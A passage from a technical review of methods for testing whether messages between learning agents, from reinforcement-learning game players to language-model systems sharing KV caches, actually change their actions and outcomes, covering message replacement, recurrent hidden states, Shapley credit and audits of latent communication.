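A listener can use a message and still act the same way without it, because something else it receives points to the same action. Suppose a listener works like the one in the all-zero example, except that token A adds 3 to its preference for up and token B subtracts 3. When the listener clearly sees a ball above it, the observation adds 8, so the preference is 11 after A and 5 after B. The listener goes up more than 99% of the time in either case, and the KL divergence is about 0.007 nats, well below the threshold. When the ball is out of sight, the observation adds nothing, so the preference is 3 after A and −3 after B, and the divergence is 2.7 nats.

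The token has the same weight in the calculation each time. To detect this kind of redundancy between the observation and the message, the analyst should test four conditions: neither changed, only the observation changed, only the message changed, and both changed. Deleting the ball from the listener's input could produce an input the listener never met in training, so the analyst should preferably use games with limited vision and compare timesteps when the ball happens to be in view with timesteps when it is not.

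Messages can also duplicate each other. If two partners warn the listener about the same obstacle, replacing either warning alone may have no effect because the other is still there, so the lines for both partners are flat. Replacing both at once shows whether the listener needs at least one of them. The same can happen with two tokens in one message or, if the agent has memory, with messages from different timesteps.

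A score based only on moves also stays flat for an agent that passes messages on without changing its own moves. Re-running the episode with the message perturbed would show whether the relayed message changes what a third agent does.

*What are you saying?* (Meli, Morasso and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the channel seemed irrelevant to individual actions but not to behaviour as a whole. Three agents had to reach three targets without colliding. The researchers compared agents that learned what to send with agents that sent fixed kinds of information, such as their nearest target or chosen action, and with agents that sent nothing. Reward dropped suddenly during training in all versions, but the drops were smallest for the agents that learned what to send.

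The researchers then applied integrated gradients to the learned policy and found that the messages had no significant effect on the choice of action, which depended mostly on the agent's own velocity and the position of a target. But in recordings of the agents' behaviour, they found causal links between the messages of different agents, and between the messages of two agents and each other's position and velocity. They concluded that the messages help nearby agents avoid collisions indirectly, and that looking only at how a policy maps inputs to actions misses this.

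This result is a good reason not to dismiss a channel because of a flat line, since integrated gradients can miss effects that replacing a message would reveal. But it is weak evidence that the messages prevented collisions. The causal links come from recorded data, and the method that finds them assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones. An agent computes its messages from positions and velocities, so its messages could predict later movements even if no other agent used them, as in the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues. Replacing the messages, re-running the task and counting collisions would directly test whether the messages prevented them.

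The analyst could also use the classifiers to check whether the speaker is signalling while the line is flat, but would have to train them on the timesteps below the threshold, which Wolff and colleagues left out.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one: that a message changed an action, that it changed the outcome, and that the agents use the channel for a particular purpose.

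Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a 6 by 6 grid. Each agent sent the other a single bit. One agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving 0 and 4.5% of the time after receiving 1. The researchers conclude that the messages systematically influence the receiver. But these frequencies come from recorded play, and both agents could see the whole grid in this experiment, so the message and the move may both have depended on where the goals were.

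Hill and colleagues also replaced every message with 0. The success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and the average number of steps rose from 4.39 to 4.43. They take this as confirmation that the agents actively use the messages. In a harder version with limited vision, success fell from 31.9% to 30.3%. With 1,000 games per condition, the standard error of the first difference in success rate would be 1.4 percentage points, so the 0.8-point drop could easily be chance. But sending 0 every time does not change messages that were already 0, so the experiment disturbs only part of the communication and may underestimate its value.

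The researchers suggest that 0 might come to mean "I am targeting the first goal" and 1 "I am targeting the second". Neither the frequencies nor the success rates show whether it does. To test this, one would have to check whether the bit predicts the speaker's goal and whether switching it makes the listener head for the other goal.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
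| The message changed this action | A shift in the action distribution when only the message changes, to one the speaker really uses | Different actions after different messages in a log |
| The message changed the outcome | Different results in re-runs from the same state, with the chance in later steps averaged out | A high sensitivity score |
| The agents use the channel for a stated purpose | Correct predictions of what they will send and do in new situations designed to test that purpose | A classifier's accuracy, or a drop in reward under noise |

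Even the first claim can be uncertain for a single move if the agent samples its actions. At the coordination timestep, the probability of up is 0.80 after token A and 0.10 after B. If the listener went up after A, the chance that it would have done something else after B is at least (0.80 − 0.10)/0.80, or 87.5%. Token C lowers the probability of up only to 0.60, so the chance is between 25% and 50%, and the action probabilities alone do not determine where in that range it falls. An analyst who controls the random numbers can reuse the same draw with each token and get a definite answer for that draw.

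The first two claims are independent. In the bandwidth example, the message changes the action but hardly affects the outcome. In the relay example, it may change the outcome without changing the listener's own move.

### Explanations tested by changing the game

Claims about purpose are the hardest to establish, and researchers who explain agents with saliency maps have often made them without testing them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used such maps to explain game-playing agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

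Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations by changing the state of the game itself, which keeps the picture on the screen consistent with the rules. The most famous explanation is that agents playing Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, have learned to aim at tunnels. This seems plausible because agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps show that the tunnel strongly affects their choices. If the explanation were right, the tunnel should matter about equally wherever it is. But its effect weakened when the researchers moved the bricks to one side and grew when they moved them to the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

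In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the agent's own character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its place in a familiar sequence of moves. When the researchers fixed the score, counted it down or set it to random values, the agent earned less reward, and the size of the loss depended on the change. The maps stayed nearly the same. The agent did depend on the score, but the maps did not show how.

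The researchers also tested whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach. For one of five enemies, recorded play showed a modest correlation in this direction (−0.275 between distance and saliency). When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.028, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. The maps were useful for exploration here, since all three tests began with a hypothesis drawn from one. The Breakout result refutes only the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, and the agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels in certain places.

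Message replacement avoids one problem with blurring frames, which is that the game would never produce a blurred frame, because the listener has usually received the replacement token before. But inferring a purpose from a spike requires the same leap as inferring "aiming at tunnels" from a bright patch. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating the explanation so that an experiment can refute it. For Pong, the explanation could be that the score is high when the balls land far apart because the listener has learned that token A means its partner is going down, and so it goes up. If so, when the analyst turns the whole game upside down, the speaker should send the token that means "up" and the listener should go down. If the score stays high but the agents go for the same ball, the explanation is wrong or holds only for the original layout.

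More recent work evaluates such methods more systematically, but mostly by measuring performance. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test, which has the same two halves as the noise check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these halves comprehensiveness and sufficiency and lists them among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. The two can give conflicting results, as with the two partners who send the same warning. Removing one partner's messages does not reduce the listener's performance, which suggests that those messages are unimportant. But keeping only those messages also preserves performance, which suggests that they are all the listener needs.

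Another check tests whether an explanation depends on what the agent has learned. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced the trained weights of Atari agents with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps for 1,000 states in each of four games. A faithful map should change a great deal. When the output layer was randomized, maps made with the blur of Greydanus and colleagues changed less than maps made by covering parts of the screen. An analyst could randomize a listener's weights in the same way and recompute its curve on the same recording. If the spikes remain after every layer is random, they reflect something about the inputs and not what the agent learned.

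None of these tests compares an explanation with the true mechanism, which nobody knows for a trained network. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, see this as the central problem. They rebuilt the Atari console in software to provide a complex system whose workings are fully known. Their version reproduces all 64 supported games exactly and provides gradients, so researchers can test explanation methods on it. But only the console's workings are known, and an agent that plays on it is as opaque as before.

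A known mechanism is easier to build for a communication channel. The analyst can hand-code a listener that follows the token when the balls will land more than half the wall apart and ignores it otherwise, then run the test without using that rule. The correct curve is known at every timestep, so any spike in the wrong place is an error in the test. The analyst can also add a second source of the same information and see how much of the curve goes flat.

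## Agents with a hidden state

The agents in Pong and Collectors have no memory. Many other agents have a recurrent policy, which passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each timestep to the next. This lets an agent act on a message long after receiving it. Wolff and colleagues left recurrence out partly because it makes the effect of messages harder to analyse. They propose extending the test to recurrent agents by tracking how a replaced message changes the hidden state over time, but they did not try it. Nobody seems to have published this extension in full for a communication channel since, although most of the methods it needs exist.

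Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write a recurrent policy as two functions, one that updates the hidden state and one that gives the action. With the message separated from the rest of the observation, these become

h_{t+1} = f(h_t, o_t, m_t),

a_t drawn from π(o_t, m_t, h_t),

where h_t is the hidden state that the agent brings into timestep t. A message at timestep 3 can affect the action at timestep 8 because it changes h_4, which changes h_5, and so on up to h_8.

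Networks differ in whether they update the hidden state before or after computing the action. In those of Jaques and colleagues, the message enters the recurrent layer, and the network computes the action from that layer's new state. To measure the message's immediate effect in such a network, the analyst has to hold fixed the hidden state from before the message arrived. Fixing the new state instead would block the message's only route to the action, so the score would be zero for every agent.

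### Stored at step 3, used at step 8

Suppose the speaker in the two-ball game sends token A at step 3 to tell the listener which ball to take, and no later message affects what the listener does. Both balls are still far away, so the listener stores the information and doesn't use it until step 8, when it goes up with probability 0.9. If it had received token B at step 3, that probability would have been 0.1.

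The one-step test misses this delayed effect. At step 3, swapping A for B does not change the listener's action distribution, so the score is zero. At step 8, the analyst swaps only the message arriving then and keeps the hidden state, which still contains the information from A, so the score is zero again.

To find the effect, the analyst replaces the message at step 3, runs the network on the recorded inputs for steps 4 to 8, and lets it update its hidden state each time. At step 8 the KL divergence is

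0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats.

This is more than the score at the coordination timestep in the three-action example, yet the one-step curve is flat.

Real recurrent networks can behave this way. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, studied a network that looks for bank fraud in a customer's history of logins, transactions and changes to account settings. In one case it gave a fraud score of 0.84 after 286 events. The latest transaction contributed only 0.001 to that score, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48 and the event just before the latest one contributed 0.24. The settings change had been followed by a login and then a transaction, a familiar pattern in stolen accounts, so the network had enough evidence before the last transaction. This case is extreme. Across all the sequences that the network flagged, the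 latest event contributed 41% of the score on average and the earlier events contributed 59%.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own measures of coordination. The measures compare a message with the listener's next action, so they cannot detect information that takes several symbols to send and affects the listener only afterwards.

### A table of effects

A table can show immediate and delayed effects together, with a row for each timestep at which the analyst replaces the message and a column for each timestep at which the listener acts. Each cell contains the KL divergence of the original action distribution from the one after the replacement. The table below shows the example. It also includes a message at step 5 that has only an immediate effect. Replacing that message lowers the probability of one of two possible moves from 0.6 to 0.3.

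| Message replaced | Action at 3 | Action at 4 | Action at 5 | Action at 6 | Action at 7 | Action at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Step 4 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 5 | | | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 6 | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 7 | | | | | 0 | 0 |
| Step 8 | | | | | | 0 |

The effects of messages on actions can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each message and a column for each action, both in order of time. The one-step test fills in only the diagonal, where the message and the action share a timestep. Cells to the right of the diagonal show delayed effects, and cells to the left are empty because a message cannot change an earlier action. A row shows when a message affects the listener, and a column shows which messages an action depended on.

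A very similar quantity appears in research on time-series models, which make a new prediction whenever new data arrive, such as a hospital patient's hourly measurements. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) defines the importance of an input at time a for the prediction at time b, which corresponds to one cell of the table.

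They also show how badly a diagonal measure can fail when an effect is delayed. In one test, a label changes from 0 to 1 when the first spike appears in a particular data series, so the correct explanation is known. In a second version, the label changes two timesteps after the spike. They scored each method on how well it ranked the true cause above all other inputs, where 1 is perfect. FIT, which measures an input's importance for the prediction at the same timestep, scored 0.803 without the delay and 0.002 with it. Their own method, WinIT, scored 1.0 and 0.996. DeepLIFT, which they class as gradient-based, needs little compute and still scored 0.887 and 0.883, so something like it might help to shortlist delayed effects in a channel.

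*NVExplain* (2026) also produces a table of past inputs against future predictions, but computes its entries from the size of changes in the model's internal state. These changes may not affect any action, so such a table would not replace the intervention.

The full table takes much more computation than the diagonal. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and the channel has five possible messages, so each message has four alternatives. The diagonal takes 500 · 4 = 2,000 forward passes, or runs of the network. For the full table, replacing the message at step 1 means replaying 500 steps, replacing it at step 2 means replaying 499, and so on. That comes to 500 · 501/2 = 125,250 steps for each alternative, or 501,000 forward passes in total. This is practical for a small network but may not be for a large one.

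One way to reduce the total is to follow each replacement for a limited number of steps. A window of 50 steps reduces it to about 95,000. Leung and colleagues found that results on the delayed test improved until the window was long enough to include the two-step delay, then levelled off. An analyst can likewise lengthen the window until no new effects appear, but may stop too early. If a message matters only 200 steps later, windows of 50, 60 and 70 steps would all miss its effect.

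The larger number of cells also raises the threshold. An analyst who builds a null distribution from listeners trained on random tokens should take the highest value in each whole table, because a threshold based on the diagonal alone would let through too many chance results among the 125,250 cells.

### What to hold fixed

Bento and colleagues list three ways to handle the hidden state when perturbing the inputs of a recurrent network. One can freeze it and perturb only the latest input, treat it as a single extra input that stands for the whole past, or perturb the entire sequence. They chose to perturb the entire sequence because the first method leaves out the effects of earlier events and the second does not separate them. Their network's input is a fixed history, but an agent's actions also change its later inputs, so there are four useful procedures for an agent.

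The simplest test is the one-step test, in which the analyst keeps the earlier hidden state, replaces the message and reads off the action distribution. Jaques and colleagues hold the hidden state fixed in this way when they compute influence, to remove any dependence on earlier timesteps. The score measures the effect of the new message on an agent with the same memory as in the original episode.

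The second procedure is recorded replay with a changing hidden state, as in the example. The analyst replaces one message and feeds the listener all later observations and messages as recorded. Since these later inputs are unchanged, any change in a later action must come through the listener's memory. If the network also receives its own previous move as an input, the analyst should feed it the recorded move.

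Third, the analyst can re-run the environment from the timestep of the replacement and let both the agents and the environment respond, which gives the total effect. Both runs should use the same random seeds, so that the balls start in the same directions and the agents sample their actions with the same random numbers. Each source of randomness is safest with its own sequence of random numbers. If they share one, an extra draw by one agent shifts all later draws, and the runs can diverge for reasons unrelated to the message. As a check, re-running with the original message should reproduce the recording exactly.

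Even with matched seeds, a large KL divergence late in a re-run is hard to interpret. The listener may be at the top of the wall in one run and at the bottom in the other, so we should expect its action distributions to differ. Outcomes such as the number of balls caught, averaged over several seeds, are easier to compare.

In the fourth procedure, the analyst re-runs the game, gives the listener the replacement message at step 3, and lets it move. Before step 4, the analyst restores the hidden state that the listener had at that point in the original run, then lets the game continue. The listener now has no memory of the replacement message, so any remaining effect must come through the world, including the other agent. This procedure seems to have no published precedent for communication channels.

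| Procedure | Later inputs | Hidden state after the replacement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step test | None | Not used | Immediate effect |
| Recorded replay | As recorded | Changed | Delayed effect through memory |
| Re-run | React to the change | Changed | Total effect |
| Re-run with restored hidden state | React to the change | Original state put back once | Effect through the world |

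In the stored-message example, restoring the hidden state before step 4 removes the entire effect, because the listener's move at step 3 was the same with either token. A different listener might move down as soon as it receives B and store nothing. Recorded replay would then show no effect at step 8, but the re-run would show one, because the paddle would be lower on the wall. Restoring the hidden state would not remove that effect.

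When a message acts through both memory and the world, the two effects need not add up to the total. Suppose the listener catches the ball in 90% of re-runs with the original message and 30% with the replacement. If the analyst sends the replacement but restores the original hidden state, the listener catches the ball in 80% of re-runs, so changing only the world lowers the catch rate by 10 percentage points. If the analyst instead forces the original move at step 3 but leaves the changed hidden state in place, the listener catches it in 50%, so changing only the memory lowers the rate by 40 points. Changing both lowers it by 60 points. The other 10 points are lost only when the listener has both moved the wrong way and stored the wrong information.

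The analyst should restore the listener's hidden state only once. Restoring it at every timestep would also remove the listener's memory of what it saw in the new run, which is part of the effect through the world. The speaker may have a hidden state too, and not restoring it keeps the speaker's reactions in the result.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) warns that some attribution methods for time-series models cannot separate a direct effect from one that passes through another variable when the data depend on their own past. In a channel, replacing the message at step 3 might change the listener's reply, which changes the speaker's message at step 6 and, in turn, the listener's move at step 8. Replaying the recorded messages excludes this indirect effect because it keeps the message at step 6 fixed, while a re-run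 includes it.

### Two hidden states side by side

An early version of the test for agents with memory comes from *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), a study of how to train agents to communicate. Agents often fail to learn this because a listener has no reason to pay attention to random symbols, and a speaker has no reason to send anything better to a listener that ignores it. The researchers therefore added two terms to the training objective. One encourages the speaker to send different messages in different situations, and the other encourages the listener to act differently when it receives messages.

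The listening term needs a measure of how much all the messages so far affect the current action. To get it, the researchers run the listener's network twice over each episode, starting from the same hidden state and using the same recorded observations and moves. The second run receives zeros in place of the real messages, so the two hidden states develop separately. The KL divergence between the two runs' action distributions at each timestep estimates a multi-timestep version of CIC.

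Zeros could be as misleading here as in any other channel, so the researchers train the network on them. An additional loss trains the second run's distribution to predict the first run's as well as possible without the messages. The best possible prediction is the listener's average behaviour over all the messages it might have received, given the same observations and moves. The researchers use the L1 distance between the two distributions for the listening term because it made training more stable.

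In the stored-message example, suppose the speaker is equally likely to send A or B at step 3. The best prediction without messages is a 0.5 probability of up at step 8. With A, the probability is 0.9, and the score is about 0.37 nats. This score is much lower than the 1.76 nats in the table because it compares A with the average of A and B, while the table compares A with B.

The two-stream method needs only two passes per timestep, so it takes far less compute than the full table. But it shows only that some earlier messages affected the action at step 8, and the analyst still has to replay individual replacements to find out which. The second run also receives the listener's previous moves, which can reveal part of what the messages contained. If the listener starts moving up at step 6 because of token A, the network can predict from that move that the listener will probably keep moving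 up. The score may therefore drop after that move, even though the listener still depends on the message.

Eccles and colleagues train the listener itself on messages set to zero, which suits their purpose but changes the agent. To study an agent that is already trained, it would be better to train a separate copy of its network on those messages.

A one-step version, which removes only the latest message and keeps the earlier ones, did not improve on the baseline when used as a training objective. This suggests that the longer history matters. The one-step version could still be useful as a measurement.

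The method helped agents communicate in two tasks. In the first, which lasts a single step, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and the listener has to name the sum of that digit and its own. None of 50 training runs succeeded without the additional terms, while 88% succeeded with the listening term, 98% with the signalling term and 100% with both.

### Treasure Hunt

The second task, Treasure Hunt, has agents with memory. Four vertical tunnels lead down from a horizontal tunnel at the top, and the treasure is at the bottom of one of them. One agent, the collector, can reach the treasure but has to search the tunnels one by one. The other, the finder, moves along a separate tunnel at the bottom, where it can see the treasure but not reach it. Each agent sees only a 5 by 5 square around itself. The finder can send one of five symbols at every timestep. Whenever the collector gets the treasure,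 a new one appears in a random tunnel. An episode lasts 500 timesteps.

Eccles and colleagues counted a run as good if its final reward was above 13, the highest reward in 50 runs without communication. With an ordinary channel, 28% of runs were good. The share was 64% with the listening term, 84% with the signalling term and 94% with both.

The researchers then examined two of the runs with both terms, those with the median and the best final reward. In the median run, the finder goes to the rightmost tunnel and reports for the rest of the episode whether the treasure is there. When it sends one particular symbol, the treasure is in that tunnel about 75% of the time. In the best run, the finder uses several symbols for different tunnels, but less reliably.

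In the median run, another symbol carries almost no information about where the treasure is, since each tunnel has a 20% to 28% chance of holding the treasure when that symbol is sent. Yet the collector moves down 73% of the time when it receives the symbol. The symbol may give the collector some other information, or the finder may just tend to send it when the collector would be going down anyway. The correlations in the logs cannot distinguish these explanations.

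To test the link between symbols and tunnels, the researchers intervened on the channel. From timestep 100 onwards, they replaced all the finder's messages with the symbol that most strongly indicates a particular tunnel. They measured how long the collector took to reach a square near the bottom of that tunnel, just before the treasure would come into view. The averages over 100 episodes, with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows:

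| Run | Ordinary messages | Constant symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100.6 ± 14.7 timesteps | 36.1 ± 3.3 timesteps |
| Best | 85.4 ± 14.1 timesteps | 41.3 ± 7.9 timesteps |

The constant symbol cut the travel time by 64% in the median run and 52% in the best run. This is better evidence about the symbol's meaning than a drop in performance under noise, because the researchers predicted where the collector would go and it went there sooner. Part of the reduction arises because the treasure is usually in another tunnel in ordinary play, so the finder often has no reason to send the collector to this one. Repeating the test with each of the other symbols would show how specific the response is.

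The experiment does not show when the collector needs the message or whether the collector remembers it. The override lasts up to 400 timesteps, so even a collector without memory could follow the symbol, which arrives at every step. To test memory, the analyst could send the symbol for only one or a few timesteps and then return to the finder's own messages. If the collector kept heading for the indicated tunnel, the analyst could restore its original hidden state halfway and see whether it turned back.

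### Messages that repeat or complete each other

The finder in the median run repeats its report many times, so replacing one report may have no measurable effect, as with the two partners who send the same warning. Suppose, in the earlier example, the speaker sends A at steps 3, 4 and 5, and the listener goes up at step 8 if it has received A at least once. Replacing any one of the three messages leaves the other two, so all three rows of the table show zero at step 8. Replacing all three has an effect of 1.76 nats at that step.

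WinIT handles this by replacing whole stretches of input. To score the message at step 3, the analyst first replaces all messages from step 3 to step 8 and measures the effect on the action at step 8. The analyst then does the same for steps 4 to 8 and subtracts the second result from the first:

I(3, 8) = i(3 to 8) − i(4 to 8) = 1.76 − 0 = 1.76.

The first message, at step 3, gets all the credit. The messages at steps 4 and 5 get zero because replacing them changes nothing as long as the first one remains. If the listener instead remembered only the latest A or B, the message at step 5 would get all the credit.

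Another approach divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that Bento and colleagues also use. The analyst starts with all the messages replaced, puts the originals back one at a time in a random order, and notes how much each changes the result. A message's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. In the example, whichever message is put back first restores the listener's behaviour, and each of the three is first equally often. Each therefore gets a third of 1.76, or 0.59 nats.

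*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) applied Shapley values to individual inputs at individual timesteps in forecasts of temperatures and exchange rates. Scores computed by changing one input at a time underrated inputs that could substitute for each other. Shapley values ranked inputs better in a test that deleted inputs from new data in order of importance. The Shapley values measure how much each input reduces the forecast error, so a direct equivalent for a listener would use the listener's success in the game instead of the KL divergence.

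WinIT's difference finds the point from which the remaining messages can no longer replace the information, which helps an analyst who wants to know when the listener learned something. Shapley values divide credit more fairly among repeated messages, but they spread the effect over several timesteps, and each share could fall below the threshold for a critical timestep.

Some messages affect the listener's action only in combination. Suppose the listener goes up only if it receives A at step 3 and then C at step 4, and goes down otherwise. Replacing either message has an effect of 1.76 nats at step 8, so adding up the column gives 3.52 nats, twice the effect of replacing both. The Shapley values are 0.88 nats each. Adding up a column can therefore overestimate the messages' joint effect, as it does here, or underestimate it, as with the three repeated messages, where it gives zero.

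Calculating exact Shapley values quickly becomes impossible, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional message. To find out when inputs matter, Zhao and colleagues sample 32 random orders and use each one both forwards and backwards. Doing this for a single action and the 20 messages before it would take 1,344 replays of up to 20 steps, or about 27,000 forward passes. Bento and colleagues save time by treating old events as one group if their combined contribution is small. With their chosen cut-off, this reduced the median sequence from about 139 events to 14. Grouping could also work for old messages, but a group's total can be small because strong effects in opposite directions cancel out.

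It is usually enough to start by replacing blocks of 5, 10 or 20 consecutive messages and comparing the effect of each block with the effects of its individual messages. Only blocks with a large effect that no single message explains need the more compute-intensive calculation. Replacing the whole block also avoids sequences such as A, B, A, which a listener may never have received if its partner always repeats itself.

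### Unfamiliar hidden states and fading effects

Recorded replay becomes less trustworthy the longer it runs. After the analyst replaces A with B at step 3, the listener's hidden state may encode that its partner is going for the upper ball. But the later inputs come from an episode in which the partner went for the lower one. If these inputs contradict the stored information often enough, the hidden state may drift away from any the listener had during training. A large effect 50 steps later may then show only how the network responds to an unfamiliar combination of memory and observation.

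To check for drift, the analyst can collect hidden states from many ordinary episodes and measure how far each replayed state is from its nearest neighbour among them. If that distance is much larger than is usual for states from new ordinary episodes, the effect needs confirmation from a re-run, where the observations and the partner's messages can respond to the listener's actions. The same check is useful after restoring a hidden state, because the restored state may record an upward move when the listener's paddle has just moved down.

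Experiments on single agents suggest that trained policies can recover from some disturbances of this kind. Li and colleagues trained recurrent agents with different network designs and training methods to navigate mazes and play several simple video games. The agents kept their hidden state from one episode to the next while repeating the same task. After a few episodes, their hidden states settled into a loop that repeated along with their behaviour.

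The researchers then disturbed either the hidden state or the environment, and in both cases the agent briefly left the loop and returned. They also ran pairs of episodes that differed by a tiny disturbance and measured the average rate at which the gap between them grew or shrank over 1,000 steps. The gap tended to shrink for trained policies and to grow for networks with random weights. If the rate were −0.1 per step, for example, the gap would fall to 37% of its original size after 10 steps and to less than 1% after 50.

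Such a rate could help an analyst decide how long to follow each replaced message, but these agents had no communication channel, and a message is not a tiny disturbance. Li and colleagues also found that different behaviours have different loops. A message with a different instruction might move the listener's hidden state from one loop to another, where it could stay. A shrinking gap may therefore be a poor guide for the messages with the most lasting effects.

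Classifiers can help show what a hidden state contains. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read an aircraft's position and its distance from the nearest intruder from the hidden state of the policy that steers it. The state also kept information no longer in the current observation. Wolff and colleagues similarly suggest training classifiers on hidden states. In the stored-message example, a classifier could show whether the hidden state at step 7 still reveals which token arrived at step 3. Like classifiers trained on messages, it would not show whether the listener uses that information.

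Some agents with memory hardly use it. *SmoLSTM* (2026), a paper on a robot controller, warns that a policy trained only to imitate examples will learn to rely on the current observation, because that is the quickest way to reduce the training error. To prevent this, the training procedure hides the whole observation at 15% of timesteps, so the controller has to act from memory.

Before building a table of effects, an analyst can check whether the listener uses its memory. At each timestep, the analyst replaces the listener's hidden state with one from another episode in which the current observation is similar, then compares the action distributions with and without the swap. If they hardly differ at any timestep, the listener is acting on its current inputs and the table's diagonal is probably enough. If they differ at some timesteps, those are the columns to fill in first, because a stored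 message can affect an action only at timesteps when the listener uses its memory.

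## Language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually send each other text, so the analyst can no longer try every alternative to a message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token message could take 10^100 forms, nearly all of them gibberish, so the analyst has to pick a handful of replacements.

A language model receives the transcript of the whole conversation so far as input every time it writes something. The transcript serves as memory, like a hidden state, but people can read it and edit a single old message exactly. However, the same information often appears in several places. If the speaker proposes in round 1 that both players choose A, and the listener replies that it agrees, deleting the proposal leaves the agreement in the transcript.

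The action distribution can also be harder to measure. If the listener has to answer A or B immediately, the analyst can rescale the probabilities of those two tokens to add up to 1. If the listener first writes several hundred words of reasoning, the probabilities for its first word reveal little about its final answer. Researchers then let it finish and count how often the answer is right, so many of the studies below measure accuracy instead of KL divergence.

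### Controls for messages made of vectors

In some systems, agents pass each other internal vectors instead of text. As a language model reads, it stores vectors called "keys" and "values" for every token at every layer in a KV cache, and uses them to process later tokens. LatentMAS, the main system studied in two 2026 audits, puts the speaker's cache before the listener's, as if the listener had already processed the speaker's text. People can't read these messages, so replacing them is the main way to find out what they contribute.

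The developers of such systems credit their gains to the "latent thoughts" in the cache. But a listener might also do better simply because it has a longer cache to work with. The audits separate these explanations with several replacements:

| What the listener receives instead | What the difference from the real message measures |
|---|---|
| No message | The effect of having a message at all |
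| Zeros in the same shape | The effect of the content, mixed with any disruption from unfamiliar input |
| Random noise with the same mean and spread | The effect of the message's structure, with the same risk of disruption |
| A message produced for a different example | The effect of content about this particular example |
| A message from a speaker without the private facts | The effect of facts that only the speaker had |
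| The listener's own message, made with equal computation | What a separate speaker adds |

Giving the listener a mismatched message, one produced for a different test question, is the counterpart of shuffling messages in a channel of tokens. If the analyst shuffles the caches so that no question keeps its own, the listener still receives the same set of caches, so unfamiliar caches cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

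### Two audits of the same system

Zhang and Emu replaced the cache just before it reached the listener, the agent that gives the final answer. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on school-level maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-C) and competition maths (MATH-500). In each run, the listener answered every question once with no message, once with the real message and once with its own message. It also answered once with each of four mismatched messages of similar length, and Zhang and Emu averaged these four results.

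These conditions split the overall effect into two parts that add up exactly:

(real − none) = (mismatched − none) + (real − mismatched).

The first part is the effect of receiving a message about some other question, and the second is the effect of content about the question at hand. The results, in percentage points of accuracy, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Model | Overall effect | Mismatched message | Content about this question |
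|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-C | 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-C | 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K with the 4B model, a message about the wrong problem lowers accuracy by about 6 points compared with no channel, and the right content recovers about 5. The confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero, so the listener uses the content, but it would do about as well with no channel. On MATH-500, the channel helps a good deal, but messages about other problems provide more than half of the gain for the 4B model and most of it for the 8B model.

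On GSM8K, the 4B listener did 2 points better with its own message than with the speaker's, a difference within the error. On MATH-500, the 8B listener did 10 points worse with its own message (95% interval 2.5 to 20 points), a net difference of four questions out of 40. The MATH-500 results come from a single run on 60 questions for the 4B model and 40 for the 8B model, so they are best read as a demonstration of the method.

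Zhang and Emu also measured how far each replacement shifted the listener's probabilities for its first token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. Large shifts on GSM8K and ARC-C did not imply better accuracy, and accuracy still improved in some MATH-500 runs with small shifts. So when a listener reasons at length before answering, the shift in its first-token probabilities is a poor guide to whether the message affects its answer.

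Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, point out that the listener can often solve standard benchmark questions alone. If replacing the message makes no difference, either the channel carries nothing useful or the listener already has what it carries. They therefore built a task that the listener cannot solve alone. The speaker sees four made-up facts, each linking one random seven-letter string to another. The listener sees only a question with one string and four candidates for its partner, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

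They ran this task on LatentMAS and two other systems. In C2C, a trained network translates the speaker's cache for a different model. KVComm passes on only some of the cache's layers, 11 of 36 in this test. The percentages below are averages over three runs of 500 questions, with Qwen3-8B as the listener:

| System | Real cache | No private facts | Mismatched | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
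| C2C | 23.0 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 6.0 |
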